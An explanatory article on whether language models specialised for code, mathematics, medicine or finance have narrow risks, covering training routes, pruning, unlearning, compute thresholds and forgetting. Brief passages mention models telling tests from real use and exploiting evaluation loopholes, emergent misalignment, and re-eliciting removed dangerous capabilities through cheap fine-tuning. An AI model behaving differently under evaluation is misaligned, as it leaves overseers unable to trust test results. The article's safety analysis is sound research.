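# Do domain-specialised language models have narrow risks?

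## What is a specialised language model, and what would make its risk narrow?

A specialised language model is one that its developer has trained mainly for a single field, such as programming, mathematics, medicine or finance. General models, such as those behind ChatGPT, handle all of these fields and many more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, defines general-purpose AI by the variety of tasks it can perform. A model built for one field can still have a broad range of uses. The report counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of this kind to other tasks, from predicting how proteins interact to designing new peptides.

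One view is that a specialised model's risks are as narrow as its purpose, so a coding model might write faulty code but will not help anyone make a pathogen. This is a claim about the model's risk profile, meaning the serious harms it could cause or help with, given its abilities, its behaviour and who can use or alter it. The most important abilities here are dangerous capabilities, which could contribute to severe harm, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or automated hacking. Whether a specialised model lacks these capabilities depends a great deal on how its developer made it.

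### How developers build and specialise a model

A language model is a neural network. Everything it has learned is stored in its weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them, that set how strongly each node affects the next. Training adjusts these numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and train it further, while someone using it through a website can do only what the owner allows.

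Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The developer feeds the network trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts its weights so that it gets better at predicting each token from the ones before it. By learning to predict such varied text, the model picks up grammar, facts and many skills that nobody chose to teach it.

Continued pretraining resumes pretraining on an existing model, using a large body of text from one domain, typically billions of tokens or more. Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as questions paired with the answers the developer wants. The difference between them is a matter of scale, and many writers call both "fine-tuning". Both start from a base model, a general model that has already been pretrained, and adjust its existing weights instead of resetting them.

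### Four routes to narrowness

The most literal way to make a specialised model is to train it only on data from its domain. JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, did nearly this with Mellum, a model that completes code as a programmer types. Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues (2025), in *Mellum*, trained its 4 billion weights from scratch on about 4 trillion tokens, almost all of them openly licensed code. They added Wikipedia because the model also has to complete the comments and snippets of ordinary text that programs contain. A purer example is Mini-Enedina, a model with 37.5 million weights. Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, trained it on a single engineering problem, Timoshenko beam analysis, which is a way of calculating how beams bend.

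Far more often, developers take a general model and train it further. Code Llama, for example, is Meta's general model Llama 2 with additional training on code. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) notes that domain-specific models today are typically fine-tuned general ones, with some exceptions.

A developer can also remove abilities from a model. Unlearning means training or editing a finished model so that it loses a chosen ability or body of knowledge. Pruning is a blunter method that cuts out some of the model's components. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model, and then trained what remained on Python code. They did not measure what the pruned models could still do outside Python, so it is unclear whether the other abilities were lost. Data filtering leaves chosen material out of the training data so that the model never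 learns it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) rates careful curation and filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a model after release, and lists reliable unlearning among the problems researchers still have to solve.

The last route limits how a general model is deployed without changing the model itself. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, is a familiar example. Pavlichenko and colleagues place it among the closed services that pass requests from a code editor to general models made by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The editor and the service around the model limit its use to programming. A restricted model is a general model confined to one field by instructions, filters or access rules, with its weights unchanged. It is distinct from a specialised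 model because it keeps all of the general model's abilities.

You can't tell from a product's name which route its maker took. JetBrains has since released Mellum 2, which *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes as a general-purpose language model specialised in software engineering. Web text and general knowledge made up about 70% of the data in its first and longest phase of training. That share fell as the developers added code and mathematics, but it was still a little more than half over the whole run. Most people would call both Mellum and Mellum 2 coding models, although the first completed code inside an editor and the second also holds conversations, calls tools and plans tasks in several steps.

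### What "narrow risk" asserts

The phrase bundles together four claims, each of which can be true while the others are false:

- The model lacks dangerous capabilities outside its field.
- Nobody can restore those capabilities cheaply.
- The skill the model has within its field is not itself dangerous.
- The model behaves no worse than its base model.

It is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because it may have abilities that ordinary prompting does not bring out. Researchers call these abilities latent, and they use the term elicitation for the effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools or further training. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a general model on code, and it then answers a question about toxins with a useless Python function. The fine-tuning may have destroyed the model's knowledge of chemistry, or it may only have changed its habit of replying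 in prose. A low score on a chemistry test fits both explanations. Testers could distinguish them with a better prompt or a short round of training on chemistry questions, so a low score means little unless we know how hard they tried to elicit the capability. Dangerous capabilities could also escape notice because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

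Re-elicitation means restoring an ability that specialisation or removal seemed to have taken away. The effort it takes can be compared with the effort of teaching the same ability to a model that never had it. If restoration takes far less, much of the ability was probably still there. It can also be compared with a malicious user's alternatives. Someone who can download a general model with the ability intact has little reason to repair a damaged one, and Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download, only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. Re-elicitation also depends on access to the model. An outsider can retrain an open-weight model at will, but can retrain a closed one only if its owner offers that service or loses control of the weights.

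Whether the domain skill is dangerous depends on the field. Knowing how beams bend is of little use to an attacker, but finding flaws in software is very useful to both attackers and defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Specialising a model in finding vulnerabilities would not reduce that skill and might well improve it.

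The claim about behaviour concerns what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. The list includes it because further training can weaken a base model's safety training, and because of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples leads to broad harmful behaviour. A model like Code Llama can be compared directly with its base model. A model trained from scratch, such as the first Mellum, has no base model, so the fair comparison is with the general model that customers would otherwise have used. A restricted model has the same weights as the model it is compared with, so only the effect of the instructions and filters around it needs checking.

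Some of these claims can be true of a model while others are false. Suppose a model is trained from scratch only on source code and becomes good enough to find exploitable flaws in widely used software. It would know almost nothing about pathogens, and anyone who wanted it to have that ability would have to teach it from the beginning, because it has no suppressed knowledge of biology to recover. The model therefore lacks capabilities outside its domain, and they would be hard to add, but its skill within the domain is still dangerous. Its risk is narrow in that it is confined to one kind of harm, though that harm could be enormous.

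### The case for narrow systems

There are still good reasons to want narrow systems. Michaud and colleagues point out that a coding assistant carries a large amount of knowledge it never needs for coding. A smaller model without that knowledge may have fewer dangerous capabilities, and nobody can elicit a missing capability with a clever prompt or obtain it by stealing the weights. The smaller model may also be easier to inspect, because researchers tracing how it reaches its answers would have fewer mechanisms to untangle, and anyone verifying that it always respects some limit would have fewer situations to cover. Operating autonomously in the world requires a wide range of skills, so a system that lacks most of them has less scope to escape human control. Michaud and colleagues offer these benefits as possibilities that motivate their work, and they flag the point about autonomy as the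 more imaginative one.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) remains the fullest argument for building advanced AI as a collection of task-focused services instead of a single general agent. Drexler's main argument is economic. When developers optimise a system for a task and try to limit computation, he argues, optimisation will remove every ability that does not serve the task, because it wastes capacity. He also argues that information missing from a system's inputs, in training and in use, will be missing from its outputs. Inference can extend the given information somewhat, but no system could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language. Finally, because services are separate components, engineers can test each by itself, without wondering whether some larger goal gives it a reason to deceive them.

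The argument from information still holds, and it is the reason to take data filtering and training from scratch seriously. The economic argument is weaker, at least for language models, because developers now usually start with a general model that someone else has already paid for. The off-task abilities come at no extra cost, and removing them costs money. Drexler partly allows for this, since the costs that developers build into the optimisation need not match market prices, and developers can set them to shape the system. But then a developer must decide to pay for narrowness, because the pursuit of efficiency alone will not produce it.

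Drexler also argues that a system with a bounded task can have broad knowledge. His example is machine translation, which systems do better the more knowledge they have of history, chemistry or psychology. He considers this safe because training directs all that knowledge to translating. That was reasonable for the translation systems of 2019, but a present-day language model takes instructions in plain language, and the weights that let it translate a chemistry textbook may also let it answer questions about the contents. Safety then depends on nobody changing the instructions or the weights, which is much weaker protection than the model not having the knowledge.

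A narrow component also doesn't guarantee a narrow system. Drexler himself devotes a chapter to the "ample risks" of AI services, including that they could empower bad actors and help people build dangerous agents. JetBrains' *Introducing Mellum2* (2026) recommends the model for planning, tool selection and other subtasks inside larger systems, and says that well-scoped models make the larger system "easier to control". That may be true for engineering purposes, but the company gives no evidence that it holds for safety, and a component with little scope for autonomous action can still contribute to a system that has a lot of it.

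Leitão Filho and colleagues make the strongest claim, describing the safety profile of deliberately narrow models as bounded and that of general ones as unpredictable. Mini-Enedina gives this claim limited support. Its output always had the required structure, and its perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token, where 1 is perfect) was 1.08. They also want such a model to recognise questions outside its field, and they concede that this has to be engineered separately, because narrow training data alone do not teach a model to abstain. The larger difficulty is that Mini-Enedina analyses beams and seems unlikely to pose a serious risk, so it provides little evidence about specialistised models capable enough to do so.

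### Why training compute comes into it

The question matters legally because some rules impose duties based on the amount of computation used to train a model, whatever its purpose. This is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the EU AI Act, a model that generates language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train normally counts as a general-purpose AI model. The Act uses that term for a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The guidelines allow exceptions, so the developer of a large specialised model may have to argue that it is narrow, and regulators will need some way to judge the argument.

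A simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters (for practical purposes, the weights) and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting operations. For every token, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the network makes its prediction, and in about four more operations while the training procedure works out how to correct it. For the first Mellum, with 4 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens:

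C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²² FLOP

The hardware used supports much the same conclusion. Pavlichenko and colleagues used 256 Nvidia H100 chips for about 14 days, which would mean each chip performed some 310 trillion operations per second. That is around a third of the chip's rated peak and a normal rate for a training run.

That puts Mellum just below the 10²³ threshold. Mellum 2 has 12 billion parameters but uses only about 2.5 billion of them for any one token, so the formula takes the smaller figure. With the 10.65 trillion tokens that Kojic and colleagues report, the estimate is 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the threshold. Here the broader model is the one that exceeds it, but the formula doesn't guarantee that, because for a given model size, four trillion tokens of pure code give the same C as four trillion tokens from across the web.

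## Can a strong specialist be built without a general model?

JetBrains trained the first Mellum almost entirely on code, and it completes code well enough to sell, so a useful specialist does not need a general model. It is less clear whether a strong specialist needs one. Michaud and colleagues observe that the most competent AI systems in any given field are currently general systems that are also fairly good at everything else. If that is only because companies find it convenient to build models this way, developers could eventually make specialists that are just as strong in their fields but know little else. But if strength in one field depends on breadth, a strong specialist will usually be built on a general model and have its risks.

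### Why narrow training can fail

Michaud and colleagues designed an artificial task, compositional multitask sparse parity, to test whether a network may need broad training to learn something narrow. The parity of a string of bits (0s and 1s) is whether it contains an even or odd number of 1s. The network receives some control bits, which act as switches, and a longer string of task bits. Each switch that is on selects certain positions in the longer string, and the network has to give the parity of the bits at all the selected positions. It has to learn which positions belong to which switch.

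Suppose there are two switches and the task bits are 1 0 1 1 0 0. Switch A picks out positions 1, 3 and 6, and switch B picks out positions 2, 4 and 5.

| Switches on | Bits that count | Number of 1s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | even |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | odd |
| A and B | all six | 3 | odd |

Michaud and colleagues call a problem atomic if one switch is on and composite if several are. A network that can already solve the atomic problems has an easier way to solve a composite of two of them, because the combined total is odd exactly when one part is odd and the other is even.

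The main experiment used four switches, each tied to four of 64 task bits, so the composite problem required computing the parity of 16 bits. When the training data included the atomic problems, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite problem within two billion examples, and those that succeeded typically needed fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained only on the composite problem learned it, even though they had more practice on it, since it made up only a fifth of the examples in the mixed training.

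They probably failed because a network that tracks only 15 of the 16 relevant bits does no better than chance at predicting their parity, so training gives it almost no sign that it is close. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. With atomic problems to practise on, a network can find each group of four separately, compute the four parities in one layer and combine them in the next. This explanation is incomplete, because 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer (one layer between input and output) still learned the composite problem, although more slowly, and they had no second hidden layer in which to combine the parities.

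Michaud and colleagues describe the task as fairly contrived and say it is unclear whether real tasks show such strong effects. The extra training also consisted of atomic problems that were components of the composite one, and nothing in the experiment suggests that unrelated material would have helped as much. If programming works the same way, a coding model needs whatever programming builds on. That may include arithmetic, logic and enough English to understand a request, but it is hard to see why it would include virology.

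### Cutting a specialist out of a general model

A developer who needs broad training to teach a skill could still discard the other abilities afterwards. One way is pruning, usually followed by some recovery training to repair the damage. Another is distillation, which trains a new, smaller model to imitate the outputs of a large one. These outputs give probabilities for all possible next tokens, so they carry more information than the correct answer alone.

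Michaud and colleagues compared these methods on Python files from GitHub. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B and gave it recovery training, distilled small models from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and trained other small models from scratch. For the same final size and amount of Python data, the pruned models predicted Python text substantially better than the others. The researchers call this finding tentative, partly because they did not adjust the training settings to suit each model. The comparison also leaves out the resources used to train Llama originally, from which the pruned models benefited directly. The result is good evidence that someone who already has a general model should prune it, but it does not show that a specialist trained from scratch with the same total resources would be worse.

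The researchers estimated how much removing each component would change the model's predictions on Python, then pruned the components that seemed to matter least. They also tried removing components at random. Targeted pruning did better at first, but after moderate recovery training the two versions performed almost identically. The model's Python ability does not seem to be located in separate components from its other abilities, so this kind of pruning may be a poor way to remove hazardous knowledge.

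This test has a weakness, however. The researchers pruned both neurons and dimensions of the residual stream, the channel through which a model's layers pass information to one another. Their estimates of importance correlated well with the true effects for neurons (0.80) but hardly at all for the residual stream (0.05), so some of the targeted pruning was close to random. The researchers say a more sophisticated method might separate skills better.

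They had some success with small networks trained on two unrelated families of parity problems. After they pruned a network to keep one family, a little more training could often bring back some of the other, though this varied a lot between networks. They then tried training on the wanted family with a penalty that pushes whole groups of weights towards zero. In the network they examined most closely, this removed the unwanted skill, and they could not recover it. They tested the Llama models only on Python, so they could not tell whether those models had lost their unwanted skills in the same way.

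Other developers prune a model to make it smaller but want to keep its general abilities. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning as a Domain-specific LLM Extractor*, made medical and legal versions of Llama 2 by removing half of the weights in the layers they pruned. Their method first estimates how much each weight matters for ordinary web text, then uses that estimate when scoring the weights on medical or legal examples. The pruned models performed comparably to the full model on tests in those fields. Zhang and colleagues kept the weights that matter for general text because pruning for a single task damages a model's command of language and its ability to handle different kinds of work. There is therefore little reason to assume that the smaller models are bad at everything outside medicine or law.

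### What breadth did for Code Llama and BloombergGPT

*Code Llama* (2023) compares the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's coding model, which started from Llama 2, with an identical model trained from scratch on the same data, about 85% of it code. By the end of training, the model trained from scratch had only reached the loss (a measure of prediction error) that Code Llama had reached about halfway through, with 240 billion fewer tokens, and the gap was still growing. But Llama 2 had already been trained on 2 trillion tokens, roughly eight times as many as Code Llama had saved by that point. Starting from Llama 2 still saved Meta computation because that model already existed.

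*BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 50-billion-parameter model that Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained from the start on a mix of 51% financial and 49% general text. Bloomberg wanted the best possible results in finance while keeping the model competent at the other work its staff do. Even the financial half was broad, since about four-fifths of it came from a crawl of websites with financially relevant information. Although the model was built for finance, the general half of its corpus included about 21 billion tokens of biomedical papers from PubMed Central, more than four times the amount of text in the corpus that Bloomberg had written itself.

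BloombergGPT beat the existing models by wide margins when Wu and colleagues compared them on financial tasks. Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared BloombergGPT's published scores with those of two general OpenAI models. The scores below are rounded percentages, and higher is better.

| Task | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
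|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of financial news | 51 | 79 | 86 |
| Judging sentiment towards a particular subject | 75 | 78 | 88 |
| Classifying headlines | 82 | 75 | 86 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 52 | 57 |
| Answering numerical questions in a conversation | 43 | 60 | 76 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on every task except finding names. Li and colleagues suggest that the general models may have done better because they were larger. The general models were also trained differently to follow instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of breadth. Still, a large private archive of financial documents was not enough to keep the specialist ahead.

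Much narrower models did better than either on some of these tasks. A small language model fine-tuned on headlines scored 95%. A simple statistical model that labels words scored 83% at finding names after training on similar documents, but the same kind of model scored only 17% when its training data came from elsewhere. GPT-4 did better on numerical questions about financial reports, scoring 78% when prompted to reason step by step, against 69% for a model built for the task. Narrow training worked best for assigning one of a few labels to a piece of text and fell behind on questions that took several steps of reasoning.

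### What code and ordinary text teach each other

If broad training helps, some parts of it may help more than others. Several earlier studies reported that training on code improves reasoning in general, which would mean that a coding specialist also gains general ability. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, tested this by training models from scratch on a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. They separated pure code (standalone programs stripped of comments and explanations) from documents that mix code with ordinary language. They then removed the pure code, replaced it with more of everything else and compared the results.

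The models trained with pure code were much better at programming than those trained without code, but they scored 14.38% lower in mathematics on average. The gap was largest on hard problems and almost absent on GSM8K, a set of simple word problems. Part of the gap must exist because taking out the code left room for more mathematical text. Even so, pure code did not bring the general improvement in reasoning that the earlier studies had suggested.

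Zhao and colleagues attribute that improvement to text that sets out reasoning in clear steps, whether or not it contains code. To test this, they trained a classifier to recognise the structure of code and used it to select mathematical texts with a similar structure. When these texts replaced part of the ordinary mathematical data, mathematics scores rose by 17.56% on average, while programming scores fell by only about 1%.

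Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, after 3,331 fine-tuning experiments in which they damaged code in different ways. Disrupting the code's structure did more harm than disrupting its meaning, and pseudocode or flowcharts could be as effective as real programs. The experiments started with general models, so they show what code can add to an existing model, not what an untrained model could learn from it. But both studies suggest that the skill that carries over from code is breaking a problem into steps. Real programming data contain many comments, tutorials and notebooks that explain such steps, so an ordinary coding model will probably gain more general ability than one trained on Zhao and colleagues' pure code.

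A general model seems to do best with a modest share of code in its training data. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) analysed 92 open models and found that about 15–25% code gave the best balance between language and coding tasks. In short training runs, *MegaMath* (2025) found that adding 12.5% or 20% code slightly improved step-by-step mathematics, while a third or more made it worse.

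The evidence on whether general text improves coding is more divided. In the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), a mixture of 70% code, 20% text and 10% mathematics beat both pure code and a mixture with 85% code. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) describes similar experiments for a model called Mify-Coder. They began with a code-only model and settled on 78% code, 12% text and 10% mathematics. Zhao and colleagues found that mathematical data raised scores by 37.11% on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, but lowered them by 17.30% on CruxEval, a test of reasoning about code.

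Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, found the opposite for all but the smallest models. They trained 117 models on pure code, then repeated the whole series with 30% general text and again with 70%. General text helped small models that had little code to learn from, but at about 0.94 billion parameters, pure code was better at every amount of data they tested. They compared models that had seen the same amount of code, so the mixed models did worse even though they had seen general text as well.

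These results may differ because the teams measured different things. Luo and colleagues measured how well their models predicted production code held out from training. The Qwen and Mify developers used coding benchmarks, which often state the problem in English. A model could be excellent at continuing a source file but poor at understanding what somebody wants. If that is the explanation, training on general text mainly improves a model's ability to follow instructions. That ability makes a coding model more convenient, but also easier to use for other purposes.

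Some breadth helps even within programming. *Scaling Laws for Code: Every Programming Language Matters* (2025) compared repeating the data for one programming language with adding data from another. For most languages with little data available, adding a second language worked better.

### Narrow, or only weak?

Narrow training works in some fields. Michaud and colleagues point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad corpus of text. AlphaFold 3 succeeds without training on encyclopedias or novels, although general language models can now do some protein design as well. Small models trained on carefully filtered code, such as Mellum, are another example. Wu and colleagues cite language models trained only on scientific or medical text that outperformed much larger general models of their time.

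In driving, protein structure prediction and code completion, the input always takes much the same form, there is plenty of data, and it is fairly easy to tell a good output from a bad one. A car's driving software, for example, only has to turn sensor readings into steering and braking. A language model for doctors or bankers is harder to build without a general model, because its users ask questions in their own words and the documents it works from assume a lot of knowledge about the world.

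Narrowly trained language models have a reassuring safety record so far, but most of them are small. According to Luo and colleagues, most prominent coding models have 32 billion parameters or fewer. They think this is likely due to a shortage of good code and the need for fast responses, rather than a lack of benefit from larger models. Learning code takes an unusual amount of data. At a fixed training budget, their model with 150 tokens of code per parameter did better than one with 20, a standard ratio for ordinary text. Within the range they tested, code-only models kept improving as they grew. A developer with more data could therefore build a much stronger model, and the safety record of the small ones would be little evidence of whether it was safe.

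Testers could compare a specialist with a general model of the same size and training compute to find out whether the specialist is limited by its narrow training or by being a weak model. If the general model can help with a dangerous task outside the specialist's field and the specialist can't, even after serious elicitation, narrow training is probably the reason. If both fail, the specialist may be too weak, and testers would need to repeat the comparison with larger models. None of the studies above made this comparison for dangerous capabilities. The distinction matters because the next model tends to be stronger, but it will still lack the missing knowledge unless someone supplies it.

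### Many skills or one algorithm

How strong a narrow model can become also depends on what general models have learned. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. A model's apparent generality may come from a large collection of separate skills, each with its own circuit (a set of connected features that does a particular job). It should then be possible to move the programming circuits into a smaller network and get a model that programs well but can do little else. Alternatively, a model's intelligence may come from a single general algorithm. A specialist as strong as a general model would then need that algorithm too, so it might be very difficult to make one that was both strong and narrow.

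The two possibilities have quite different safety implications. If skills are separate, a strong coding model could be almost as far from competence in biology as an untrained network. If they rely on a general algorithm, the coding model could reason about biology but would lack the facts, which a user might supply in a prompt or a short round of fine-tuning. Improving the model's coding would also help it learn everything else faster.

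There is evidence both that models reason with one general algorithm and that they rely on separate skills. Training on Zhao and colleagues' mathematical data improved competitive programming but harmed reasoning about code, which counts against a single algorithm. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) also favours separate skills, reporting that particular kinds of data generated by simple algorithms improve particular reasoning skills. But step-by-step structure seems to help across fields, so at least some mechanisms are probably shared. The random pruning result fits either view, since separate skills could be spread across the same components. Even if skills are separate, narrow training may not work. The parity task consists of separate skills, but networks trained only on the composite problem never learned it.

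Some advocates of specialised AI still want it to have breadth. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues that real problems, such as clinical decisions, cut across many fields, so it proposes societies of specialists. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also argues for specialisation, but it measures progress by how quickly AI learns new tasks.

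That speed could also help decide between the two views. Researchers could take coding models of increasing strength and count how many examples each needs to learn an unrelated subject. If the strongest coders need far fewer examples than the weak ones, they share some general ability with models trained on everything, and their lack of knowledge outside programming would be a poor guide to how long they will stay narrow.

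## How much general ability survives specialisation?

Most developers can build a strong specialist model by starting from a general one. The general model has already learned a good deal of chemistry, history and law, and its risks outside the new field depend on how much of that it keeps after specialisation.

Many developers measure how much general ability a model loses through specialisation by giving it and its base model the same general tests. A large loss counts as a fault because customers who buy a security model, for example, also want it to follow instructions and understand a report. The most common test is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to virology, on which guessing scores about 25%. MMLU-Pro is a harder version, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

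### Four specialised models and their base models

Alibaba's Qwen team built Qwen3-Coder-Next to run coding agents. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the team trained the general model Qwen3-Next on trillions more tokens, mostly code and related web pages, and then fine-tuned it on programming tasks.

DeepSeek built the mathematics model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) from a coding model, which it had made from a general one. It has since released a stronger system, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), but that system focuses on formal theorem proving, so the older model is more useful for comparing general ability.

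KMed-31B is a medical model from the South Korean company NAVER, meant to run on a hospital's own computers. Its developers trained separate copies of Google's Gemma 4 on different kinds of medical task, then trained a single model to reproduce what the copies had learned (*KMed-31B Technical Report*, 2026). The security model is Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*.

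| Field | Specialised model | Base model | Training added | General scores, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Qwen3-Next | Trillions of tokens | MMLU 87.9 → 87.7; MMLU-Pro 80.9 → 80.5; GPQA 73.5 → 74.5 |
| Mathematics | DeepSeekMath-Base 7B | DeepSeek-Coder-Base-v1.5 7B | 500 billion tokens of mathematics, code and general text | MMLU 49.1 → 54.9; BBH (hard reasoning tasks) 55.2 → 59.5 |
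| Medicine | KMed-31B | Gemma 4 31B | About 100,000 examples | MMLU-Pro up 0.8; GPQA up 3.2; following instructions down 2.7; using tools down 2.6 |
| Security | Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B | 5 to 8 billion tokens, then about 2 million examples | MMLU 69.8 → 68.3 |

The KMed figures are changes in points, measured when the model answers without reasoning first. The "before" score for security is from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own instruction-tuned version. Cisco's reports give different amounts of security text for the same stage. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, give 5.1 billion tokens, while Yang and colleagues give 8 billion.

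None of these models lost three or more points on any test in the table, and several scores rose. Qwen3-Coder-Next also improved outside its field, from 69.6 to 83.1 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Its developers attribute this to reasoning skills that carried over from code.

Some models lose more general ability. Google made MedGemma from Gemma 3, and the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) reports that the version with 27 billion weights scored 60.2 on MMLU-Pro, down from Gemma 3's 67.5. On Global MMLU Lite, a multilingual test, the score fell only from 75.1 to 74.5. An evaluator who ran just one of these tests could report either a clear loss or almost none.

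The way a test is run can affect a model's score as much as its training does. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) lists an MMLU score of 60.2 for an earlier Cisco security model, against 67.9 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the developers took this as a hint that the earlier model's knowledge was narrow. Yang and colleagues tested the same model a few months later, and it scored 66.0. Its weights had not changed, so the difference of nearly six points came from the test set-up, and it is larger than any loss in the table.

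A specialised model can also forget part of its own field while keeping most of what it knows about others. The KMed developers found that training Gemma 4 on consultations improved its conversations with patients and doctors but lowered its accuracy on difficult medical questions. They cite another team's medical model, whose score rose from 9.5 to 33.2 on a test of health conversations but fell from 22.4 to 17.6 on a test of expert knowledge.

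Developers limit these losses partly by mixing general text with the domain data. In the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, the version trained on the chosen mixture of code, text and mathematics scored 62.9 on MMLU, against 42.8 for the version trained only on code. But the code-only version scored slightly higher on the two coding measures, with 49.8 and 40.3 against 48.3 and 38.3. The developers could have made a narrower model with little loss of coding ability, but they wanted to keep its general abilities.

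### What a quarter of the compute buys

The amount of specialised training is a poor guide to how narrow a model becomes. The largest Qwen2.5-Coder model has about 32.5 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the general series behind it saw 18 trillion tokens, and the coding models then saw another 5.5 trillion. The formula C ≈ 6ND gives the compute for each stage:

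General training: 6 × (32.5 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Specialisation: 6 × (32.5 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Specialisation therefore took 5.5/23.5, or about 23%, of the total. The parameter count cancels out, so the share is the same for the smaller models in the series.

Only about 70% of the main 5.2 trillion tokens were code, and the rest were general text and mathematics. If only the code counts as specialisation, including a final 300 billion tokens from whole software projects, its share of all training tokens falls to about 17%. The calculation assumes that the coding model started from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) trained on all 18 trillion general tokens. If the checkpoint had been trained on only half of them, all the specialised training together would account for 38% of the total.

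After this extra training, the coding model scored 79.1 on MMLU, compared with 83.3 for the general model of the same size, and 50.4 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 55.1. The two models scored almost the same on MATH, a set of competition problems (57.2 and 57.7), and on a test of school science (70.5 and 70.4).

DeepSeek built DeepSeek-Coder-33B by the first route, training it from scratch, mostly on code. In the Qwen developers' tests it scored 39.4 on MMLU, about half the Qwen coding model's score. It was also trained on far less data, roughly 2 trillion tokens, so narrow training can't explain the whole gap. Still, the two models are almost the same size, and a buyer would learn little about their general knowledge from the label "coding model".

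An average score also doesn't show in which subjects the model got worse. A drop of 4.2 points across 57 subjects could be a slight decline in all of them or, if the subjects count equally, a fall to guessing in about four and no loss in the other 53. The Qwen model's scores in science and technology subjects fell by 5.8 points, more than the average. MMLU doesn't measure whether a specialised model can still help with a dangerous biological task, so finding out requires testing that task.

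### Why further training causes forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a neural network learns something new. It happens because the same weights serve many purposes. When a developer trains a model on contracts, training changes whichever weights will reduce its errors on contracts. If some of those weights also help with chemistry, the model can get worse at chemistry, because nothing in the contract data corrects the loss.

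A simple approximation shows what determines the damage. Suppose the base model is already so well trained on its old tasks that small changes to its weights would not improve them. If further training changes the weights by Δw, then

increase in old loss ≈ ½ Δwᵀ H Δw

where H describes how sharply the old loss rises when the weights move in each direction. Large changes do more damage than small ones, and changes in directions that matter to the old tasks do more than changes in directions that don't. Mixing in general text helps because the old tasks then have some influence on the direction of training.

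Full fine-tuning allows every weight to change. Low-rank adaptation, usually called LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and learns a restricted correction to them. A layer of the network stores many of its weights in a large table W, and LoRA replaces it with

W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and thin, and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so LoRA adjusts only about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. The correction can alter the layer's behaviour in at most 16 independent directions, which usually leaves more of the old behaviour alone.

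Biderman and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. LoRA preserved more of the base model's ability outside those fields, but in its standard settings it also learned substantially less within them. The weight changes from full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings allow. A developer who chooses LoRA because it is cheaper will therefore tend to produce a specialist that is closer to the base model.

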